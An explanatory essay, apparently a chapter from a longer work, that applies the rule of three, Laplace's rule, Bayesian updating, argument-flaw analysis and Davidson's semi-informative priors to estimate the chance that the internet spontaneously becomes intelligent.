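None of the scientists and writers who have argued about the internet waking up seems to have published a numerical probability. The few estimates they have given are in words, and nearly all concern consciousness. When an interviewer asked Koch whether the internet could become conscious or already was, he answered "That's possible" and called it a working hypothesis (*The Nature of Consciousness*, 2012). Pigliucci, in Science 2.0's *Consciousness and Internet*, took him to mean that an awakening was a serious possibility.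 Dennett gave Slate the least hopeful answer, "unlikely in the extreme".

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel told New Scientist that the internet "might already have a degree of consciousness" (Brooks, 2009, *Unknown internet 2*). On his blog the same year, he guessed that humanlike consciousness would not evolve spontaneously from the Net, though someone could engineer it (*When Net Becomes Consciousness*, 2009). The two views are compatible, because a degree of consciousness is much less than a humanlike one, but either view alone would give the wrong idea of his position.

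Such phrases are hard to turn into numbers. In 1951 American intelligence analysts agreed that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". When their senior colleague Sherman Kent asked what odds they had in mind, the answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent. Dennett's phrase could likewise mean one in a hundred or one in a billion.

### Forty-four silent years

The internet adopted its present protocols, the rules its computers use to exchange data, in 1983. In the 44 years from 1983 through 2026, there has been no known case of spontaneous intelligence.

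Surgeons face the same problem when they estimate the risk of a complication they have never seen. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend dividing 3 by the number of patients, a method called the "rule of three". The result is the upper end of a 95 per cent confidence interval, or roughly the highest risk that fits the record reasonably well. For 44 years, the rule gives 3/44, or 6.8 per cent a year.

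The 3 is an approximation. If the annual chance is p, the probability of 44 silent years is (1 − p)^44. This equals 5 per cent when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/44) ≈ 0.066.

So the exact limit is 6.6 per cent, and any higher chance would have produced a record with no events less than one time in twenty. The shortcut works because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Richard Browne, in a letter published in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems Comments and Replies*, suggested dividing by n + 1.7 instead of n, which also gives 6.6 per cent here.

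The limit excludes high chances but doesn't distinguish between low ones. If the chance were one in a million a year, the probability of 44 silent years would be 99.996 per cent, compared with 100 per cent if the chance were zero. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about three million silent years.

Laplace's rule of succession gives a single estimate instead of a limit. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace wanted the probability that the sun will rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen every day so far. He assumed that the daily chance was constant but unknown, and that every value from 0 to 1 was equally likely at the start. Under the same assumptions, if something has failed to happen in n trials, the probability that it happens in the next one is

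1/(n + 2).

Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of an event as if you had already seen two extra trials, one in which the event happened and one in which it didn't. After 44 years without the event, the estimated chance for the next year is 1/46, or 2.2 per cent.

This estimate is less informative than it looks. Before any evidence, the rule gave the internet an even chance of becoming intelligent in its first year and a 91 per cent chance within ten. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, points out that the ten-year figure would be 99 per cent if each trial were a month instead of a year, although nothing about the world would have changed. The rule also gives a chance of 1/46 to anything else that hasn't happened in 44 years, however implausible, such as everyone on the internet writing in Latin.

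Other equally respectable starting assumptions give different answers. A common one, the Jeffreys prior, puts more weight on chances near 0 and near 1, and gives 1/90 for the next year. Priors with still more weight at the two ends can bring the figure as close to zero as you like. Statisticians call all of these "noninformative", but Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, argue that the name is wrong when nobody has yet seen the event, because the choice of prior then strongly affects the result.

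Using the 6.6 per cent limit as the estimate can backfire, even when the aim is to be cautious. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare disorders, after about 13,000 correct negative results. The rule of three puts the test's false-positive rate at no more than 3/13,000. With that upper limit, the chance that she had the disorder was about 2 per cent. With a more realistic rate of 1 in 14,000, it was about 5 per cent, so using the limit understated the danger by more than half. Similarly, if strange behaviour appeared on the internet, someone who used 6.6 per cent would be too ready to blame a spontaneous intelligence, and might overlook an AI system that a company had built and lost control of.

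A longer record can set a much lower limit on the rate. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used the 200,000 years our species has survived asteroids, eruptions and other natural dangers. If the annual rate of extinction is μ, the chance of surviving for t years is e^(−μt). At a rate of 1 in 14,000, humans would have had about a one-in-a-million chance of lasting this long, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000 they would have had a one-in-ten chance, so the true rate is probably lower than that too. By the same one-in-ten standard, the internet's record shows only that the annual chance of intelligence emerging there is probably below about 1 in 20.

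The extinction figure may be biased, because only a species that had survived could calculate it. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues found that this has little effect in most of their models. If extinction rates were very high, the few species that lasted long enough to do science would usually have reached that stage early, so they would look back on a short history. The bias is severe only if reaching that stage always takes a fixed and very long time, which the researchers consider implausible. Their limit doesn't cover dangers that our ancestors never faced, such as the internet.

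### What silence does to each claim

Suppose you start with even odds between two hypotheses: the internet cannot become intelligent spontaneously, or it has a 10 per cent chance of doing so each year. Forty-four years without intelligence emerging would be certain under the first hypothesis, but would have a probability of 0.9^44, or just under 1 per cent, under the second. Those years therefore shift the odds by about 100 to 1 towards the first hypothesis and reduce the probability of the second from 50 per cent to about 1 per cent.

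| Annual chance, if not impossible | Probability of 44 silent years | Belief in this chance, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 1% |
| 1% | 64% | 39% |
| 0.1% | 96% | 49% |
| 1 in a million | 99.996% | 49.999% |

Someone who was 90 per cent sure that the chance was 10 per cent should now be only 8 per cent sure. But if they had started out 50 per cent sure that the chance was one in a million, they should still be about 50 per cent sure.

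The first row is close to the sufficiency claim, because an annual chance of 10 per cent since 1983 would have made the internet 99 per cent likely to wake by now. How much the silence weakens the likelihood claim depends on the claim's deadline. For at least an even chance of waking within ten years, the annual chance must be at least 6.7 per cent, and the silence reduces a 50 per cent belief in the claim to 5 per cent or less. If the deadline is a century, an annual chance of 0.7 per cent is enough, and the belief falls only to 42 per cent. The silence is therefore strong evidence against the view that the internet would wake soon. It barely affects the possibility claim, which is true even if the chance is one in a trillion.

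These figures count 1983 and 2026 as equally good tests, but the network had only a few hundred computers in 1983. If a network needs about 10 billion devices, the size Koch gave in 2013, only the last 14 years are useful evidence. The upper limit then rises to 19 per cent a year, and the probability that the yearly chance is 10 per cent falls only from 50 per cent to 19 per cent.

The record is even weaker evidence if the chance grows in proportion to the number of devices. If that number had doubled every two years throughout, the 44 years would be equivalent to only about three and a half years at today's size, and the record couldn't rule out even a 50 per cent chance for the coming year. Growth has slowed since the early years, so the record is stronger evidence than this calculation implies.

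A supporter can also put the threshold above the internet's present size. Scientific American put the number of active connections at about 15 billion in the mid-2010s, and BBC Science Focus cites a forecast of 125 billion connected devices by 2030. If a mind needs 100 billion connections, the lack of any sign of one so far isn't evidence against the claim. But if supporters raise the threshold whenever the network passes it, the claim can't be tested.

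People might also have failed to notice an intelligence on the internet. Kevin Kelly, a technology writer, considered on his blog The Technium whether astronomers' methods of looking for alien civilisations could find one there. Those methods pick out signals that stand out from random noise, but the internet is full of human messages, so signals that look like the work of a mind are normal there. Kelly concluded that we have no idea how to detect a global AI in this way. The test of whether a network can do what none of its members can is hard to apply for similar reasons.

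Suppose there was only an even chance that anyone would have noticed by now if the internet had become intelligent. If the chance of that happening is 10 per cent a year, the probability of having seen no sign of it is then about 50 per cent instead of 1 per cent, and belief in this hypothesis falls from 50 per cent to 34 per cent. Nearly all of that 34 per cent is the probability that the internet is already intelligent but undetected. Anyone who explains the lack of evidence this way therefore has to accept that a hidden mind may well exist today. That seems hard to believe of a human-level mind, because reaching goals in the world usually has effects that someone has to pay for, repair or explain.

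### How likely is the argument to be wrong?

Some arguments give far smaller probabilities than any record could. The earlier calculation about random programs, for example, gave a chance of about 3 × 10^-262. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) explains that we shouldn't take such a number at face value, because an argument gives the probability of an event only if the argument is sound, and it might not be.

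Let X be the event and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. It looks solid, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that it contains a serious flaw, and if it does, the chance of the catastrophe is one in a thousand. The total is

10^-9 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 10^-6,

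or about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Almost all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

Most arguments have more than a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a flaw. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get about 1 to 2 per cent of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on the arithmetic. An argument can also fail because its model leaves something out. In 1954 American physicists expected their Castle Bravo nuclear test to release the energy of 4 to 8 megatons of TNT. It released 15 megatons because they had ignored the contribution of one form of lithium.

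Safety calculations for particle accelerators have had similar trouble. Some physicists worried that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York might create "strangelets", hypothetical clumps of matter that could convert the Earth into strange matter. One influential analysis put the risk below 2 in a billion for each year of operation. It had around 30 steps, so even a one-in-10,000 chance of error in each would give the analysis about a 0.3 per cent chance of containing a mistake. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw. The argument relied partly on Earth's survival so far, but any observers would find that their planet had survived, however dangerous the universe was. Their corrected estimate was below one in a trillion, so the flaw was harmless, but nobody could have known that beforehand.

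*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist who worked on the safety of a later machine, the Large Hadron Collider, spoke of probabilities below 10^-40. If we replace only the 10^-9 in the formula with 10^-40, the answer is still one in a million. The same is true for 10^-262, a figure that assumes nothing on the internet searches better than random guessing.

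Ord and colleagues argue that doubt nearly always raises an estimate as low as one in a billion because, although a flaw could mean that the risk is lower than the report says, there is hardly any room below that figure. For the same reason, doubt lowers an estimate near certainty. If an argument for the sufficiency claim has a one-in-ten chance of being flawed, it can't support a probability much above 90 per cent unless there is some other reason to expect intelligence to emerge in the internet.

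The formula shows that a claim of "less than one in a billion" needs much more support than one persuasive argument. But it doesn't provide a probability for the internet, because it requires an estimate of P(X | not A), the chance of the catastrophe if the argument is flawed. If that chance were one in a billion instead of one in a thousand, the total would again be one in a billion. Ord and colleagues accept that P(X | not A) is the hardest number to estimate, and that few people would claim to know it for the Large Hadron Collider.

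Several independent arguments would make an estimate more reliable, because all of them would have to fail for the conclusion to lose its support. The safety case for the Large Hadron Collider used three in sequence. Small black holes should evaporate. If they didn't, they should keep their electric charge, and collisions in nature would already have revealed the danger. If that argument failed too, the survival of dense stars shows that any black holes able to consume the Earth quickly would not form. The arguments against an intelligent internet are that random search is hopeless, routers don't learn from success, and programs on the internet hardly evolve. These are less independent, because a single unnoticed process that improved the network as a whole would undermine all three.

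### What should we compare the internet with?

A good comparison can be far more informative than a short record in which nothing has happened. Winkler and colleagues describe a new dye for medical scans that had caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8 per cent for the risk. But doctors already knew that the standard dye caused such reactions in about 0.15 per cent of patients, and it was reasonable to expect the new one to be broadly similar. Starting from that expectation, the researchers got an upper limit of 0.11 per cent and a best estimate of 0.022 per cent.

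There is no standard internet that could serve the same purpose as the old dye. The possible reference classes (groups of similar cases from which to take a rate) differ enormously.

| Comparison | Record or estimate | Annual chance it suggests | Main difference from the internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone networks | About 150 silent years | Below 1 in 50 | They ran almost no software for most of that time |
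| Ambitious technologies | Davidson's best guess for AGI in its first year | About 1 in 300 | People are trying to build them |
| Forests | About 350 million silent years | Below 1 in 117 million | They contain no computers |
| Life on Earth | One success in about four billion years | About 1 in 4 billion | We could only find ourselves on a planet where it succeeded |

The figures for telephones and forests are upper limits from the rule of three, and the others are rough estimates. The largest figure is about 80 million times the smallest. Each comparison leaves out something that might matter a lot.

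Davidson developed a way to use such comparisons when forecasting AGI. He replaces Laplace's even chance in the first year with a more plausible figure, 1/N, taken from reference classes. In the simplest version, the chance for the next year after n years of failure is

1/(N + n).

Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2. The internet's 44 silent years have very different effects depending on where we start.

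| Chance in the first year | Chance next year, after 44 silent years | Chance within the next 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 in 46 | 69% |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 144 | 41% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,044 | 9% |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000,044 | 0.01% |

The record changes the first row a lot and the last row hardly at all, so anyone who starts with a low chance ends with nearly the same chance. Davidson calls his method "semi-informative" because it uses some outside knowledge but leaves out most of what people know about how the thing might come about. For AGI he favoured a first-year chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. In 2021, allowing for more researchers and computing power as well as more years, he put the chance of AGI by 2036 at about 8 per cent, with a plausible range from 1 to 18 per cent. He deliberately ignored how capable AI systems had become.

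A commenter on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* called the method useless because there is no clear "first trial" whose probability anyone could judge. Davidson answers part of this objection by starting with a longer period. Someone who thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of success in the first 20 years can work out the matching chance for a year or a month, and the forecast stays nearly the same whichever period is used. A commenter on *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI Timelines* notes that the same starting figure should also apply to mind reading or highly accurate ten-year forecasts, since they belong to the same reference classes. Davidson shares this worry and limits the first-year chance so that the method doesn't predict too many new inventions.

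His figures don't apply directly to the internet. He says the core reason for giving AGI more than a tiny chance is that a scientific field is trying to build it, and such fields have often succeeded. By definition, nobody is trying to produce a spontaneous intelligence. The figure of 1 in 300 therefore applies to AGI that people build deliberately.

Davidson recommends using several reference classes and giving more weight to the more relevant ones. For the internet, the estimate then depends on the least relevant class. If we give 99 per cent of the weight to life on Earth and 1 per cent to ambitious technologies, the average is about 1 in 30,000 a year, and almost all of it comes from ambitious technologies. Cutting their weight to 0.1 per cent lowers the average to about 1 in 300,000, and we have no measurement that shows which weight is right.

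He also sets aside some probability that AGI is impossible, usually 10 per cent. A much higher probability of impossibility seems reasonable for spontaneous intelligence on anything like today's internet, since the existence of brains doesn't show whether a network could become intelligent this way. If you are 90 per cent sure that it is impossible, and otherwise think the chance is 1 in 1,000 a year, your overall estimate is 1 in 10,000 a year. That is a sensible number for a bet, but under your hypotheses the internet's actual chance is either zero or 1 in 1,000.

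*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends the use of such rough numbers because doing nothing is also a decision, and imprecise, disputed expert judgements may be all there is to base it on. The paper compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against the launch. The engineers had no large trials to rely on either, but hot gas had damaged seals on earlier flights, so they knew how the shuttle could fail and had seen the early stages of that failure.

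Ord and colleagues suggest checking an estimate for a rare disaster against the smaller, more common events that the same theory predicts, and the internet could offer evidence of that kind. If programs on the internet were evolving towards intelligence, copying errors should have produced worms with modest new abilities that nobody wrote, long before they produced intelligence. Security companies already collect and analyse enormous numbers of malicious programs. If they examined 300 million independent samples and found no such worm, the rule of three would put the rate below one in 100 million per sample. If they found a few, researchers could estimate the rate of one step that evolution towards intelligence would need.
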